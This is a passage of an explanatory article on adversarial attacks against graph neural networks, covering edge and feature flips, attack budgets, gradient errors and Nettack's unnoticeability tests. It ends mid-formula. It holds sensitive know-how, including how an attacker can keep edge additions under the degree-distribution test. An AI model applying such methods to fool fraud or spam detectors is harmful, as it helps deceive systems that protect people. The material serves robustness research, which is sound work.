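# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks as discrete optimisation: searching over edges and node features

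## Graph neural networks and the attack problem

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph, which is a set of items joined by links, and classifies the items or the whole graph. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the graph that makes the model classify something wrongly. The change might add or remove a link between two items, or switch a property of an item on or off. Each of these is a yes-or-no choice, so finding the most damaging small set of changes is a discrete optimisation problem.

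### Graphs and the two classification tasks

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In Cora, a small collection of research papers that appears throughout this literature, the nodes are 2,708 papers and the edges are 5,429 citation links. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words it contains, and belongs to one of seven subject classes.

An attributed graph, whose nodes have features, can be represented by two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for each node, with $A_{uv}=1$ if an edge joins $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for each node and a column for each feature. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) treats citations as undirected, so $A$ is symmetric and each edge fills two entries, $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$. For the Cora citation graph, $A$ has about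 7.3 million entries, of which only about 11,000 are 1. An edge flip adds or removes an edge by changing both of its entries from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

In node classification, the model receives the classes of a few nodes and predicts the classes of the others. Kipf and Welling supplied 20 labelled papers per class, or 140 in total for the Cora citation network. Training also uses the words and citations of the unlabelled papers, but not their classes, which makes the setting transductive.

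Graph classification works on many separate graphs, each with a single label. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, give the example of classifying drug molecules by function, where atoms would be the nodes and chemical bonds the edges. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) observed in their review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, that most attacks and defences concern node classification. Most of what follows uses the citation example.

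### How one paper's prediction comes to depend on another

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is a frequent victim in attack papers. In its two-layer form it computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A}XW^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

The symbols are these:

- $I$ is the identity matrix. Adding it to $A$ gives every node an edge to itself, so that a paper's own words count towards its own prediction.
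- $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde{d}_u$ is the number of neighbours of node $u$ plus one.
- $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. Its entry for $u$ and $v$ is $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u\tilde{d}_v}$ if an edge joins them or if $u=v$, and 0 otherwise.
- $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are weight matrices, which training adjusts. The first turns word features into a shorter list of hidden values, the second turns hidden values into a score for each class. Together they are the parameters, $\theta$.
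- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
- Softmax turns each node's scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

The output $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $c$ for node $v$, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, which is the sum of $-\ln Z_{v,y_v}$ over those nodes, where $y_v$ is the known class of $v$.

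Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's values with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours. The formula does this twice, so information travels two steps. Suppose that paper $a$ has a citation link to $b$, that $b$ has one to $c$, and that there are no other links. If we ignore ReLU, the weight of $c$'s words in the prediction for $a$ is the corresponding entry of $\hat{A}^2$, $\frac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{6}}=\frac{1}{6}$, even though no link joins the two papers. The weight of $a$'s own words is $\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{6}=\frac{5}{12}$. Adding a link between $a$ and $c$ gives each paper two neighbours, so every entry of both $\hat{A}$ and $\hat{A}^2$ becomes $\frac{1}{3}$. This single edge flip doubles the weight of $c$'s words and cuts the weight of $a$'s own words by a fifth, which may be enough to change the prediction if $c$ belongs to another subject.

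The nodes whose features or edges can affect a prediction form its receptive field. For a two-layer GCN, this is roughly every node within two steps, though normalisation means that an edge to a node outside this range can also affect the prediction. In the original chain, adding a link from $c$ to a fourth paper $d$ raises $\tilde{d}_c$ from 2 to 3, which reduces $c$'s weight in the prediction for $a$, even though $d$'s words do not reach $a$.

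Combining a node's features with its neighbours' helps because linked papers tend to share a subject, a tendency known as homophily. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN reached 79.8% accuracy, against 55.9% for a two-layer network without the links. So a good part of the model's accuracy depends on information from other nodes, which other people may control.

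Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, pointed out that drawing on many nodes for each prediction could make a model either more robust or more fragile. A prediction might survive the corruption of one node, or that corruption might spread to many predictions.

### The attack as constrained optimisation

An attacker starts from the graph $(A, X)$ and looks for a changed graph $(A', X')$ that does the most harm. For a model $f_\theta$ with fixed parameters, and for features that are also 0 or 1, the problem is

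$$\max_{A',\,X'}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A',X')\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| + \sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}| \le \Delta,$$

where all entries of $A'$ and $X'$ must again be 0 or 1. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the model's output is. The constraint counts changes: the first sum adds one for each edge flip, the second adds one for each switched feature, and $\Delta$ is the total budget. With $\Delta=3$, an attacker could add two citations and switch one word.

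Budgets from different papers are not always in the same unit. Jin and colleagues write the constraint as the number of entries in which the new matrices differ from the old ones. Taken literally on an undirected graph, that rule counts every edge flip twice, whereas the sum over $u<v$ counts it once. Some attacks must also satisfy a per-node budget, which caps the changes at any single node.

The problem as written describes evasion, in which the attacker changes the graph after training and $\theta$ stays fixed. In poisoning, the attacker changes the graph before training, so $\theta$ depends on $A'$ and $X'$, and the attacker's optimisation contains training as an inner optimisation.

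The problem has the same form for graph classification, except that the label belongs to a whole graph instead of a node. For both tasks, Dai and colleagues also require that the changed graph still belong to its original class. Without this condition, an attacker could "succeed" by turning the graph into a real example of another class, and the model's new answer would be correct.

### Targets and the margin

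What goes into $\mathcal{L}$ depends on what the attacker wants. A targeted attack aims at the prediction for one node (Jin and colleagues allow a small set). A natural quantity here is the classification margin, which Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, define as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$M_v = Z_{v,y_v} - \max_{c\ne y_v} Z_{v,c}.$$

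If the model gives a paper on neural networks a probability of 0.6 for its true subject and 0.3 for the runner-up, the margin is 0.3. If an attack changes these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.5, the margin is −0.1 and the model misclassifies the paper. Zügner and colleagues reverse the sign of this margin, replace the probabilities with their logarithms, and maximise the result, $\max_{c\ne y}\ln Z_{v,c}-\ln Z_{v,y}$. This expression rises above zero exactly when the prediction becomes wrong, and the search can use increases in it to measure progress while the prediction is still right.

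A global attack tries to lower the accuracy over many nodes with one shared budget. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) call targeted attacks "local" in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, and other authors call global attacks "untargeted". A global attacker wants to increase the number of misclassified nodes, but this number changes in whole units and has no useful gradient, so attackers optimise a differentiable surrogate loss instead. Unlike in a targeted attack, they must also decide how to divide the budget among nodes. A node with a small positive margin is probably easy to flip, one with a large margin may require changing several edges, and one whose margin is already negative needs no further changes.

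Targeted attacks also differ in which nodes the attacker may change. A direct attack changes the target's own features or edges. An influencer attack changes only other nodes and relies on the model to propagate the effect to the target. Zügner and colleagues have in mind a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the prediction for another account he does not control.

Their experiments give an idea of how much this restriction weakens the attack. In each run they targeted 40 nodes that a simple substitute model had classified correctly: the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest, and twenty at random. The budget for each target was its number of neighbours plus two. On a version of Cora, a GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly when trained on the clean graph, 1% when trained on graphs with direct changes, and 67% when trained on graphs with influencer attacks through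 five of the target's neighbours. The 1% was obtained with a generous budget for a direct attack, enough to remove every one of the target's edges and make two more changes. The influencer result is perhaps more informative, because it has no counterpart for a model that classifies each input separately with fixed parameters.

### What the attacker knows

The optimisation problem depends on $\theta$, which a real attacker may not know. Researchers usually distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge about the victim model, the model under attack.

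In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters, the graph and the training labels. In the grey-box setting, the attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the parameters. The attacker therefore usually trains a surrogate model on the same data, computes the changes against the surrogate, and relies on those changes causing the same mistakes in the victim model. In the black-box setting, the attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels, and learns about the victim model by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. Dai and colleagues divide the black-box setting into three cases. The attacker may see the model's confidence in each prediction, may see only the predicted class, or, in the most restricted case, may query the model on some examples but must attack others without any queries.

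Papers define these terms differently. Jin and colleagues and *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) both separate grey-box from black-box attacks by whether the attacker has access to the training labels. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) has only two levels, separated by whether the attacker knows the model's parameters. A poisoning attack takes place before those parameters exist, so this scheme counts every poisoning attack as black-box, including several that Jin and colleagues list as grey-box. A success "in the black-box setting" can therefore mean different things, and it is worth checking what data the attacker had.

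### Who studies this, and since when

Some systems that use GNNs already have adversaries, who can often create false links with little effort. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, lists recommendation, fraud detection and cybersecurity among the fields that now use GNNs. Jin and colleagues describe fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit to evade a detection model, and spammers who create fake followers so that a recommender spreads their stories.

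Much of the research comes from people who want to defend graph neural networks, which explains why so many papers assume the attacker has full knowledge. Ngo and colleagues call this white-box assumption strong and often unrealistic, and prefer the grey-box setting for their own tests. Geisler and colleagues choose the white-box setting because it shows how a model behaves under worst-case noise and whether a defence helps. These positions are compatible. If a model withstands the best attack possible with full knowledge, a less informed attacker with the same budget cannot do better, but a model's failure against that attack doesn't show what a realistic attacker could achieve.

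The field dates from two 2018 papers. Zügner and colleagues introduced Nettack, a greedy method that makes one change at a time, and Dai and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. Accounts differ on which came first. Zügner and colleagues describe their own work as the first study of attacks on attributed graphs and Dai and colleagues' work as the second approach, while Dai and colleagues describe the two as parallel. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) credits Dai and colleagues with formalising the task first.

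The papers studied different problems. Zügner and colleagues attacked only node classification, but they changed both edges and features and covered both evasion and poisoning. Dai and colleagues attacked graph classification as well, but they changed only edges and covered only evasion. In their node experiments, the attacker could only delete a single edge within two steps of the target. An exhaustive search over these deletions still reduced the accuracy of a GCN on Cora from 81.0% to 70.7%.

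Researchers still disagree about how to measure such effects. Ngo and colleagues re-ran seven widely used attacks in more than 453,000 experiments and report that the choice of target nodes and how the victim model is trained can change an attack's apparent strength enough to distort comparisons between methods.

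## Why a search over discrete graphs is hard

The attacker's optimisation problem is hard for four reasons. There are too many possible sets of changes to try them all. An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot take the small step that a gradient describes. The effect of one flip depends on which other flips are made with it. Accuracy, which a global attacker wants to lower, has no useful gradient. A method can remove one of these difficulties without removing the other three.

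### The number of candidates

The version of Cora that Zügner and colleagues attacked, Cora-ML, has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Every pair of nodes is a candidate for an edge flip, which gives $2810\cdot 2809/2 = 3{,}946{,}645$ candidates. A computer can test each of these on its own. But the number of ways to choose five of them is

$$\binom{3{,}946{,}645}{5}\approx 8\times 10^{30},$$

and at a billion sets per second, checking them all would take about 250 trillion years. Five flips is also a tiny budget for a global attack. Budgets generally go up to 5% of the edges, according to *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, which for Cora-ML means 399 flips. The number of sets of that size has more than 1,700 digits. Restricting the attacker to edges at a single target node cuts the candidates to 2,809, but these still form about $1.5\times10^{15}$ sets of five.

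A gradient attack avoids trying sets of changes one by one, but it normally needs a derivative for every candidate, and nearly all candidates are edges that do not exist yet. This takes a lot of memory on larger graphs. For a citation graph of about 169,000 papers, Geisler and colleagues put the full adjacency matrix at 115 gigabytes and a list of the existing edges at 23 megabytes.

If the effects of flips added up, the search would be easy despite its size, because an attacker could score each of the 3.9 million flips once and take the five best. Feature changes do behave this way in the surrogate model of Zügner and colleagues, a two-layer GCN without ReLU. Once the attacker picks a wrong class to aim for, each feature contributes independently to the target's margin, and the gradient gives its effect exactly. The effects of edge flips don't add up even in this model, because the prediction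 depends on $\hat{A}^2$, where edges multiply one another and also change the normalisation. Zügner and colleagues therefore regard even the simplified problem as intractable to solve exactly.

An attacker also can't choose feature changes independently when the objective combines them. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) measures harm as the length of the vector of changes in the model's final-layer values. The square of that length contains products of pairs of feature changes, so the best feature to switch depends on which others are switched. The paper calls the original problem intractable, and the problem is still combinatorial after the paper simplifies the objective to a closed formula.

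### Edge flips have no small version

To fool an image classifier, an attacker can shift every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, recompute the gradient, and repeat. Each step is small enough for the gradient to approximate its effect well. In a graph, an entry $A_{ij}$ of the adjacency matrix must change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which may be too large a step for the gradient to approximate well.

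A gradient attack on a graph has to treat $A_{ij}$ as a weight that could take any value between 0 and 1. It then estimates the effect of a flip on the margin $M$ by extending the slope at the current value across the whole interval:

$$M(A')-M(A)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\Delta A_{ij},\qquad \Delta A_{ij}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{to add the edge}\\ -1 & \text{to remove it.}\end{cases}$$

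This estimate is still in use. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adds it to the current margin to predict whether a flip will change a node's label. *ATEX-CF* (2026) says an attack should choose the edge with the largest gradient because it produces the steepest change in the margin. This is correct at the starting point, but that edge may not produce the largest change over the full step.

A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose each node has a score for how strongly its own features favour the correct class, and the target's margin is the mean score over itself and its neighbours. The target scores 1 and its two neighbours score 1 and 4, so the margin is 2. With one flip, the attacker can either delete the edge to the neighbour that scores 4 or insert an edge to a new node that scores −0.5.

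If each edge has a weight, the derivative of the margin with respect to the weight of an edge to a node with score $s$ is $(s-2)/3$. This gives the following estimates:

| Flip | Change predicted by the gradient | New margin | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the neighbour that scores 4 | −0.67 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | −1.0 |
| Insert a neighbour that scores −0.5 | −0.83 | (1 + 1 + 4 − 0.5)/4 = 1.375 | −0.625 |

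An attacker who follows the gradient inserts the edge, although the deletion does more damage. This happens because the derivative divides by 3, the number of nodes currently in the average, while the actual change divides by 2 for a deletion and 4 for an insertion. The gradient therefore understates the deletion's effect and overstates the insertion's, each by a third. For a node with a hundred neighbours, both errors would be only about 1%, so in this model the problem mainly affects nodes with few links.

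With a single round of averaging, the gradient can get the size of an effect wrong but not its direction, while with two rounds, as in a two-layer GCN, it can get both wrong. For example, a target that scores 1 and has no neighbours might be linked to a node that scores 5, whose only neighbour scores −10. After one round, the target has $(1+5)/2=3$ and its new neighbour has $(5-10+1)/3\approx-1.33$. After the second, the target has about 0.83, so the link lowers the margin from 1. However, the derivative at weight 0 is +0.5, which would give a margin of 1.5 by linear extrapolation. As the weight of the link grows from 0, the margin rises slightly, then falls, passing 1 again at a weight of one third.

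An attacker may never discover such an edge. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* proposes a more accurate estimate that samples the gradient at several points between 0 and 1, but to reduce computation it first discards every edge whose ordinary gradient has the wrong sign.

Taking small steps and rounding after each one doesn't help, because rounding can erase the step. In an example from *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), a gradient update raises an entry from 0 to 0.2, and rounding returns it to 0. An attacker can postpone rounding until the end, but then spends most of the search on a graph with fractional edges, which may behave differently from the rounded one.

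One remedy is to calculate the true effect of each flip instead of using the gradient. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that choosing edges by gradient is not guaranteed to improve the attacker's objective. They score each candidate by how much flipping it changes the objective. This gives the right answer in both of the cases above, but it requires a separate calculation for each candidate and does not help when no single flip has any effect.

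### Flips that only work together

Now suppose the model averages twice and the target $v$ has one neighbour, $a$. Both score 1, so $v$'s margin is 1. Two other nodes, $u$ and $x$, are isolated and score 1 and −10 respectively. The attacker controls only $u$ and may add edges between $u$ and any other node.

Adding $v$–$u$ alone does not change $v$'s score, because every node with a path to $v$ then has a score of 1. Adding $u$–$x$ alone does not change it either, because no path leads from $x$ to $v$. If the attacker adds both edges, $u$'s score is $(1+1-10)/3\approx-2.67$ after the first round, while $v$ and $a$ still have scores of 1. After the second round, $v$'s score is $(1+1-2.67)/3\approx-0.22$, and the model misclassifies it.

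If $w_1$ is the weight of $v$–$u$ and $w_2$ the weight of $u$–$x$, the margin is

$$M = 1-\frac{11\,w_1w_2}{(2+w_1)(1+w_1+w_2)}.$$

The product $w_1w_2$ is zero whenever either edge is absent, so at the starting graph both derivatives are zero, and so are the true effects of both single flips. The remaining candidate, $u$–$a$, also has no effect by itself. Neither a gradient method nor a greedy method with exact scores therefore has any reason to prefer one first flip to another. If the attacker happens to add $u$–$x$ first, the derivative for $v$–$u$ changes from 0 to −2.75, more than twice the true change of −1.22.

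An extra change can also undo a successful attack. If the attacker adds $u$–$a$ as a third edge, the average at $u$ includes another score of 1, and $v$'s margin rises to 0.08, which makes the prediction correct again.

*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* notes that in a two-layer network, the state of one edge affects the gradient on another when the two share a node. The paper's method tolerates the resulting error when evaluating many candidates at once, because candidates spread across a large graph rarely share a node. That assumption is reasonable for a global attack, but it fails in a direct attack on one node, where every candidate edge includes the target.

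Interactions can matter even with a budget of two. The example has that budget and only three candidates, but a greedy attacker has no basis for choosing among them. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an evolutionary attack, says that a greedy approach can find the best solution for budgets of up to two and that the problem becomes much harder beyond three. The example shows that the claim about budgets of up to two does not hold in general.

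### Accuracy has no useful gradient

So far the attacker has had a margin to optimise. A global attacker instead wants to lower accuracy, which stays constant as an edge's weight varies and jumps only when some node's margin crosses zero. The derivative of accuracy therefore never shows which edge would bring a node closer to being misclassified.

An attack that maximises a surrogate loss instead of directly minimising accuracy may select the wrong changes. On large graphs, Geisler and colleagues often saw cross-entropy increase while accuracy did not fall. With two classes, if a node is already misclassified and the attack lowers the probability of its true class from 0.10 to 0.01, cross-entropy rises by 2.3 and accuracy stays the same. Lowering the probability from 0.51 to 0.49 at another node adds only 0.04 to the cross-entropy, but it produces a new mistake. An attacker could therefore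 find the changes that maximise the surrogate loss and still barely reduce accuracy.

A gradient-free method can optimise accuracy directly if there are enough nodes for small improvements to show. With a single target, accuracy is either 0 or 1, so every unsuccessful set of flips gets the same value. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that their evolutionary search would then be practically equivalent to random search, so they also use a surrogate loss for single targets.

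### How badly gradients mislead in trained models

The worked examples show that these errors are possible, but they use made-up scores and very small graphs. Two papers test for the same errors in graph neural networks trained on real data.

Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient for entries of the adjacency matrix against the actual change in loss when they changed those entries. The gradient was often a poor approximation, and in some plots even the signs disagreed. Their own attack, Nettack, calculates the change in its surrogate loss exactly, and they attribute its advantage over a gradient baseline to this difference. The baseline was the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers, adapted to keep the graph binary. They also included a random attack that links the target to nodes of other classes. The percentages below are the shares of targets that a GCN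 still classified correctly after retraining on the changed graph. Citeseer is another citation network, and PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Gradient baseline | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Random | 61% | 60% | 36% |

On the two citation networks, the gradient baseline was nearly as good as Nettack and far better than random changes. On PolBlogs, it was slightly worse than random. So gradients can guide an attack well on one graph and be useless on another. However, the comparison is between whole attacks, so it does not measure how much of the gap comes from errors in the gradient.

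Akhondzadeh and colleagues also examined interactions between edge flips by letting two entries of the adjacency matrix vary continuously and plotting a trained model's loss over the resulting square. In one plot, the gradient points towards a lower loss, but completing the flip raises it. In another, either flip alone lowers the loss, but making both raises it.

To check that these were not isolated cases, they sampled pairs of edges that met at each node of Cora-ML. They report several cases of both problems for every node, with two different loss functions. This is good evidence that the problems occur throughout the graph, but weaker evidence that they occur often, since a node in Cora-ML has about 3.9 million such pairs and the paper gives no rate.

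Their attacks on single targets suggest that interactions matter in practice. PR-BCD, a gradient attack by Geisler and colleagues, did better than the evolutionary search with a budget of one edge, but worse with two or more. With up to ten changes on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and the evolutionary search failed on 2. We would expect this if gradients rank single flips fairly well but miss combinations, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

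A gradient attack that relies on a surrogate model has a further source of error, because the gradient varies between training runs. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* reports 500 repetitions on the same graph with different random starting weights. The gradient averaged about 0.007 on one edge and 0.004 on another, and attacking the first edge was more effective. But the two distributions overlapped, so an attacker who trained the surrogate only once could have ranked the edges in the wrong order.

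*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) notes that gradient attacks on graph classifiers often perform strongly but are not guaranteed to, because predicting the effect of a binary flip means extrapolating from the gradient.

### Hard to solve, but often easy to attack

The difficulty of the search does not guarantee that graph neural networks are safe. Geisler and colleagues describe the underlying problem as often NP-complete, but NP-completeness concerns the difficulty of solving every instance exactly, and an attacker needs only one set of changes that works on one graph. If one in every million sets of five changes succeeded, Cora-ML would have about $8\times10^{24}$ successful sets, and an attacker trying sets at random would expect to find one after about a million attempts.

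The results above suggest that success is often much more common than that. The random attack on Cora-ML lowered the share of correctly classified targets from 90% to 61%, with no search beyond choosing nodes of a different class. Against its own surrogate model, Nettack needed about three changes on average to cause a mistake. The example with $u$ and $x$ defeats a greedy attacker because I gave each flip, taken alone, an effect of exactly zero. In a real graph with varied features, some first step will usually make a little progress.

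The attacker also does not have to consider every candidate. Flips outside the target's receptive field mostly waste the budget, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues require new edges to have at least one end among the nodes under attack. Geisler and colleagues argue that an effective attack need not test every possible edge. Their method, PR-BCD, works on a random block of candidates at a time, keeps the promising ones and replaces the rest. On small graphs, for a wide range of block sizes, it performed about as well as the equivalent attack on the full matrix. With a budget of 10% of the edges on Cora-ML, the block version left a GCN with 64.5% accuracy and the full version with 66.2%. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, where running the attack for longer could improve the result.

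The difficulty of the search matters more to someone who wants to know how bad the worst case is. Geisler and colleagues stress that their attacks give only an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy, since a better set of changes may exist. That bound can be well above the true value. In the experiments of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, again with a 10% budget on Cora-ML, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy to 58.5%, while the evolutionary search reduced it to 42.0%.

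## What makes a change small and hard to detect

Researchers call an attack "small" or "unnoticeable" in three different senses. The attacker may make few changes, the changed graph may pass a statistical test that compares it with the original, or the changes may leave the target's correct class as it was. An attack can satisfy any one of these conditions without satisfying the others. Papers nevertheless often move from the number of changes to the correct class by an argument like this:

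1. The attacker makes only a few changes.
2. A graph with only a few changes looks like the original to anyone who checks it.
3. If nobody can see a difference, the correct class is still the same.
4. So a model that changes its prediction has made a mistake.

A person can compare two versions of an image to check that a change is hard to notice and leaves the correct answer the same, but nobody can do this with a graph of several thousand nodes. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) observes that earlier work usually fixed a budget and assumed that an attack would go unnoticed if the budget was small enough. Zügner and colleagues doubted that a budget was enough and added two tests, one for the graph's degrees and one for its features. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), Gosch, Sturm and colleagues questioned whether small changes leave the correct answer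 the same, and found that a few edge flips can change it on synthetic graphs.

### Total, per-node and degree-relative budgets

An attacker may have a total budget, a per-node budget or both. A per-node budget is degree-relative if it depends on the node's degree (its number of neighbours).

Whether one flip is a small change depends on how many neighbours the node has. If a model averages over a node and its neighbours, adding an edge to a node with one neighbour gives the new neighbour a third of the weight in the average. At a node with 100 neighbours, the new one gets less than 1%. The table shows how many flips each of four budgets allows at these two nodes, as a share of the node's existing edges. The last row is an example from Gosch and colleagues, in which the attacker can place 263 flips anywhere in Cora, or 5% of its 5,278 edges.

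| Budget | Node with 1 neighbour | Node with 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| One flip | 100% | 1% |
| As many flips as neighbours | 100% | 100% |
| Neighbours plus two | 300% | 102% |
| 5% of all edges, no per-node limit | 26,300% | 263% |

A total budget that sounds modest can let an attacker overwhelm individual nodes. Even if the attacker spreads 263 edge flips out, they can affect 526 nodes, about a fifth of Cora, since each flip involves two nodes.

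Zügner and colleagues set the attack budget at the target's degree plus two because nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack. This budget removes most of the advantage of a high degree. Their attack reduced the share of correct predictions from 87.8% to 0.3% among targets with one to five neighbours, and from 100% to 5% among those with 100 or more. But the budget also lets the attacker delete all of a target's edges, which is hard to call a small change to the target, even if it is small relative to the graph.

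A limit on the target alone also does not restrict changes to the node at the other end of each edge. An attacker who adds 20 edges to a node with 100 neighbours changes its neighbourhood by a fifth, but doubles the neighbourhoods of the 20 other nodes if each had only one neighbour. Applying a per-node budget to every node would prevent this only if the budget depended on each node's degree.

Papers set very different budgets for attacks that they all describe as subtle. *EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for detecting added edges, considers four types of attack. One adds a single edge, two add up to as many edges as the target has neighbours, and one adds a number of edges equal to at most 5% of those in the graph. On Cora-ML, these budgets range from one edge to 399.

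### Nettack's test of the degree distribution

Zügner and colleagues argue that two networks are easy to tell apart if their degrees have very different distributions. Real networks often have something close to a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $d$ is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means fewer highly connected nodes. Nettack fits an exponent to the original graph and another to the changed graph, and rejects any edge flip that would make them differ too much:

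1. Take the nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ neighbours. Let $n$ be the number of such nodes and $S$ the sum of the natural logarithms of their degrees.
2. Estimate the exponent as
$$\alpha \approx 1+\frac{n}{S-n\ln(d_{\min}-\tfrac12)}.$$
3. Compute the log-likelihood, which measures how well the fitted power law accounts for the degrees:
$$\ell = n\ln\alpha + n\,\alpha\ln d_{\min} - (\alpha+1)\,S.$$
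4. Do the same for the degrees of the original graph, those of the changed graph, and the two lists combined.
5. Accept the flip only if
$$\Lambda = 2\,\big(\ell_{\text{original}}+\ell_{\text{changed}}-\ell_{\text{combined}}\big) < 0.004.$$

If one exponent fits the combined list about as well as two separate exponents fit the separate lists, $\Lambda$ is close to zero.

The 2018 paper has a plus sign before $(\alpha+1)$, which Zügner and colleagues later corrected to a minus in an erratum. They corrected their code in December 2021, so experiments with earlier versions enforced a somewhat different constraint. The erratum writes the bracket as $(\alpha-1)$, but the formula is a valid likelihood only with $(\alpha+1)$. With that bracket, it describes a power law with exponent $\alpha+1$, while step 2 estimates the exponent $\alpha$. Replacing $\alpha$ with $\alpha-1$ throughout step 3 makes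 the two steps agree.

The threshold of 0.004 comes from an unusually high critical p-value. Bessi (2015), in *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions*, showed that if both lists are samples from the same power law, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A conventional test rejects the hypothesis of a shared power law when $\Lambda$ exceeds about 3.84, which happens by chance in 5% of cases. Zügner and colleagues reason that someone looking for tampering would rather raise a false alarm than miss it. They therefore set the critical p-value at 0.95, so the test would reject 95% of pairs of genuine samples from the same law. They conclude that if a changed graph still passes, the change in its degrees is unnoticeable.

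If the likelihood matches the estimate and $n$ is the same in both graphs, $\Lambda$ is approximately $n\varepsilon^2/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative change in $\alpha-1$. With 2,000 nodes in the test, the threshold of 0.004 allows $\alpha-1$ to change by about 0.2%, compared with 6% for the conventional threshold. This limit is strict, but it can still leave room for an attack. If the fitted exponent is 2 and the attacker adds edges between nodes with five neighbours each, every edge adds $2\ln(6/5)\approx0.36$ to $S$. The attacker can add ten of these edges before the test rejects the next one, which is more than most targeted attacks need. An attacker who also deletes edges can make more changes, since deletions reduce $S$.

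The 95% figure is also less demanding than it sounds, because it applies to independent samples and the changed graph is an edited copy of the original. With no edits, $\Lambda$ is exactly zero, and a few edits to a large graph barely increase it.

The test does restrict some of the edges that attackers prefer. *DeepInsight* (2021), a study of the traces that attacks leave, found that Nettack tends to link its target to nodes with few neighbours. A GCN's normalisation gives such nodes more weight, but linking to them also shifts the degree statistic $S$ most. $S$ rises by 0.41 when a node goes from two neighbours to three, but by only 0.01 when it goes from 100 to 101. Zügner and colleagues found that without the test, the degrees drifted further from the original distribution as the attack continued. With their constraints in place, the attack on their surrogate model still succeeded.

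However, the test depends on the degrees only through $n$ and $S$. Suppose two graphs have the same number of nodes. In one, half the nodes have two neighbours and half have eight, while in the other every node has four. Both graphs have the same $n$ and $S$ (for $d_{\min}\le 2$), so $\Lambda$ is zero even though the degree distributions are clearly different. The test would be a better guide if the degrees followed a power law, because the exponent would then describe the whole distribution above $d_{\min}$. But the test doesn't check whether a power law fits, and *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) challenges the assumption that one usually does.

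According to *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), the approximation behind the estimate is valid when $d_{\min}$ is large. But most nodes in real graphs have few neighbours, so a large $d_{\min}$ excludes most of them from the test, while a small one makes the estimate less accurate.

It is also unclear who would run Nettack's test. It requires the degrees of the original graph, but anyone who still has that graph can find every change by comparing the two lists of edges. Xu and colleagues make the same point when they define their detection problem, and assume that the defender sees only the changed graph. Only an unusual observer, who had kept a record of the degrees but not of the edges, would need Nettack's test.

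Despite these weaknesses, the test has become a standard way to define a subtle change. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) still describes it as ensuring that changes are unnoticeable. According to the paper, the same test is used by Metattack, a global attack that alters the graph before training.

### Nettack's test of word combinations

Nettack applies a different test to features, based on which ones occur together. In Cora-ML, switching on a feature means adding a word to a paper's abstract. If an attacker puts two words in the same abstract for the first time, the overall word counts hardly change, but a reader might notice the combination.

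Zügner and colleagues therefore build a second graph, in which each node is a word and an edge joins two words that have appeared in the same abstract. For a paper $u$ with the set of words $S_u$, they imagine picking one of its words at random and moving to a random neighbour of that word. The probability of arriving at a new word $i$ is

$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j},$$

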